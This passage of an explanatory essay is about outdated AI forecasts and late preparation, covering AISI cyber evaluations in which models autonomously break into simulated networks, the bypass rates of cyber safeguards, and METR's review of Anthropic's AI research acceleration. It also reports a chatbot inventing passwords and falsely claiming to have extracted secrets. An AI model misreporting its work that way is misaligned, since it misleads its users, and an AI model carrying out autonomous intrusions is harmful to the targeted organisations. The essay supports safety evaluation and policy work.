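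The best-supported explanations for the experts' low forecasts are that they relied on outdated growth rates and on base rates from before AI could do the work. It is still unclear what explains the public's forecasts. People don't always notice what influences them, so a randomised experiment would be better evidence than their stated reasons. An easier first step would be to study the roughly one million words that members of the public wrote to explain their forecasts to the panel. Researchers could count how often those who expected little progress mentioned a viral mistake.

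## Cyber capability and the cost of late preparation

Forecasts that are too low do the most damage when people use them to decide when to start preparing. Cybersecurity is a good field for studying this because researchers test models on the kind of attack that organisations have to defend against, and defences such as replacing old computer systems can take years.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

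The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds simulated company networks and measures whether AI models can break into them without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that the attack has 32 steps and takes human professionals about 20 hours. Mythos finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later became the second model to complete one of these simulations. According to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models.

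The institute then built harder networks. It spent five months on the hardest, called Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planted way in. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into it. The table gives the figures from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

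| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row don't prove that a model always succeeds, since one that succeeds 78% of the time would have a 5% chance of such a streak. But the test was saturated the first time the institute used it. The success rate shows no difference between the two Astra models, although the newer one finished in little more than a third of the time.

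Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main limits of the result. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A real security team might have noticed an intruder within 15 hours. The test is therefore good evidence of what the model can do, but much weaker evidence of what a criminal could achieve with the public version.

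*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges involving real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top tier. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, which suggests that the labels were a poor guide to what was difficult for it.

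### What people had expected

The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that its staff had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". AFP's report, carried in Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), described the institute as caught off guard.

The institute had already shortened its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026, according to gentic.news. Doubling every eight months means growth of about 2.8-fold in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months means about 5.9-fold. Anyone who planned for 2026 using the first figure would have expected less than half the growth implied by the second.

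Some commentary from late 2025 focused on the weaknesses of the AI tools available then. A November roundup by ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, cited a Google paper that found existing AI attack tools not very successful. It also mentioned that Anthropic's chatbot had made up usernames and passwords, and had claimed to have extracted secrets that were already public. These observations were fair at the time, and ICAEW still said that AI agents had clear potential in cyberattacks. But a reader who remembered only the invented passwords would not have known how fast the tools were improving.

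Officials predicted the direction of change better than its speed. In a forecast to 2027, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would "almost certainly" help attackers exploit known flaws and increase attacks on systems without security fixes. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned of a transformation in months rather than years.

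On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that software companies were finding far more vulnerabilities, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of these attacks caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold inside a network.

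The two statements are compatible because, as the agency says in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the November attacks exploited no new weaknesses and the tools gave attackers no new capability. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The agency said that established security practices still work, but that organisations failing to do the basics now have less margin for error.

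The attacks are therefore not evidence that criminals could already do what GPT-6.2 Astra did in the test. But the rise in attacks had been under way for more than two months when the agency reported it, so anyone who waits for harm before preparing is likely to start late.

### The arithmetic of delay

If someone's picture of AI is out of date, a simple formula gives the factor by which they underestimate the length of task that frontier models can complete:

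underestimate = 2^(age of the picture ÷ doubling time)

| Age of the picture | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 years | 102 times | 11 times |

The delay matters more when preparation is slow. Suppose a hospital group needs 18 months to replace its old systems and wants to finish before AI models can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it will double five times in 18 months, so the group has to start when models can complete five-hour tasks. If its managers' picture of AI is a year old, they would have to approve an expensive project while believing that models can only complete half-hour tasks.

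With a seven-month doubling time, they would have to start at 27 hours, when someone whose information was a year old would put the figure at about eight. That is still early, but the project would be much easier to justify.

The same arithmetic applies to building tests. Zero Energy took five months to build, long enough for the time horizon to grow about 2.6-fold at the faster pace. A team that designs a test to challenge today's models may find it too easy by the time it is ready.

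All these figures measure task length, not harm, so a tenfold longer time horizon doesn't mean ten times as many successful attacks. If every organisation fixed its known weaknesses, attacks could succeed less often even as models improved. Harm can also rise much faster than task length. GPT-5.6 Sol never got into Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra got in every time it finished, so for a network like that the danger would have gone from almost nothing to serious between those two models. The amount of harm depends on who can use the model, whether its safeguards work and how well the target defends itself.

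### Deciding in advance when to act

Organisations can reduce the effect of outdated impressions by deciding in advance which measurements will make them act. AI companies do this in their safety frameworks with *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a company commits to particular precautions. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra at its top cyber threshold, "Critical", at launch, and the institute's results supported that rating.

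A higher rating is only useful if better protection comes with it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell nearly fivefold, to 8.5%. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Refusals therefore need to be backed by monitoring that detects repeated attempts, which OpenAI says it has also extended.

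A threshold has an advantage over a general impression of AI because a funny mistake doesn't change whether a model has crossed it. But a company that sets its own threshold and tests its own models has a reason to find that they fall just short. Independent tests like AISI's partly address this problem. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that such a test can add a lot and still leave much uncertain.

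### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could leave less time to make each new model safe. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold's two conditions. Capabilities must be improving, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to something else, such as faster growth in computing power.

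METR (2026), an outside reviewer, had already judged in May 2026 that an earlier Anthropic report on this risk did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk.

Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain, giving a central estimate just under two and calling a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

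METR then made its own estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work, which took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

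| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other reasonable statistical choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The index alone isn't enough to tell whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. The comparison period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make the later pace look faster. The threshold also refers to the fastest earlier rate, while METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If the fastest sustained rate had been 20% above that average, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.6.

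The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace rose to 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. Anthropic's wording seems to require only that AI be a plausible explanation, so this uncertainty may not matter. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

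METR's judgement also rests on evidence that it couldn't publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the assessors found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR on the points where the public figures are weakest. METR's team was not unanimous, and the redacted evidence often had several plausible interpretations.

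Even so, the assessment told the public something that nobody could have learned from released models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could explain the recent gains as a single jump with Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old pace. Scores from unreleased models make that explanation much less likely. They also show that even someone who tries every new release on the first day is somewhat behind.

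Experienced observers had expected less. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not anticipated substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. They follow the measurements closely, so viral failures probably don't explain their surprise.

Cotra draws a far more dramatic conclusion from the same assessment. Progress depends on computing power and better algorithms, so if computing power did not grow faster, algorithms must have improved two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments did not speed up, the researchers must have worked four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times because ideas get harder to find, and warns that if the speedup compounds, a simple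 extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Each step adds an assumption, and Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times faster, but METR treated those polls as very loose evidence. The developers in METR's 2025 trial had also believed that AI made them faster, although it had slowed them down. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR cautioned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

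### Acting on incomplete evidence

A government that waited for Anthropic to publish the redacted evidence might wait for years, while one that acted on Cotra's extrapolation might impose severe restrictions based on a calculation that turns out to be wrong. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this kind of problem the "evidence dilemma". Measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared or make some risks impossible to reduce in time.

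The 2025 edition describes two approaches that could ease the dilemma. Early warning systems trigger precautions when new evidence of risk appears, and other frameworks require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. Capability thresholds mostly follow the first approach. They let a government or company agree on a costly measure now but pay for most of it only if a model reaches the threshold. This works only if the measure can take effect quickly. The hospital group in the earlier example needs 18 months to complete its project, so a warning one month before the danger would come too late.

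Acting too early also has drawbacks. In early 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI questioned whether the apparent acceleration in METR's time horizons was real. METR's longer tasks have since made it much less likely that the acceleration is a statistical artifact. But the horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks still seems to be many times shorter than on METR's tests, so a rule timed by the tests could take effect more than a year before the problem it addresses appears.

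Rules against misuse can also hurt defenders, who use many of the same abilities as attackers. Horne credited AI with helping companies find and fix flaws faster than ever, and said that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Suppose attackers make 1% of 10,000 security-related requests, and a filter blocks 91.5% of their requests and 5% of everyone else's. It would block about 92 harmful requests and 495 legitimate ones. The filter could still be worthwhile if the harmful requests were dangerous enough, but a government that overestimated the danger would let it block too many defenders.

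How much evidence a measure needs therefore depends on what it costs if the forecast is wrong. Fixing known flaws needs very little evidence, because attackers were exploiting them before AI and would continue to do so if AI progress stopped. A more expensive project might cost £1 million and prevent 80% of the damage from a £10 million attack. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the chance of such an attack is above 12.5%. An organisation that puts the chance at 20% should approve the project, but its managers will wrongly cancel it if a funny chatbot mistake persuades them that the chance is only 5%.

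### Known effects on policy

The White House advisers Sacks and Krishnan cited the launch of GPT-5, a disappointing model, when they dismissed predictions of rapid progress. This is good evidence that the model influenced what officials said, but their statements don't show that the White House dropped or delayed any particular rule because of GPT-5.

There is also good evidence that late preparation does harm. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving UK organisations exposed to AI that can find and exploit old weaknesses. But this explanation is about money rather than forecasting. Many organisations neglected their systems long before anyone had a view on how fast AI was improving, and a manager with an accurate forecast might still have had no budget.

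Viral failures may have led some organisations to delay their preparations, but this is still a guess. Researchers could investigate by asking heads of IT when they approved their last major security upgrade and what they believed AI could do at the time. If outdated beliefs cause delay, those with the most outdated beliefs should tend to have acted last. Researchers would have to account for budgets, because an organisation that can't afford new systems may also be unable to afford the best AI models, and so may underestimate what AI can do.
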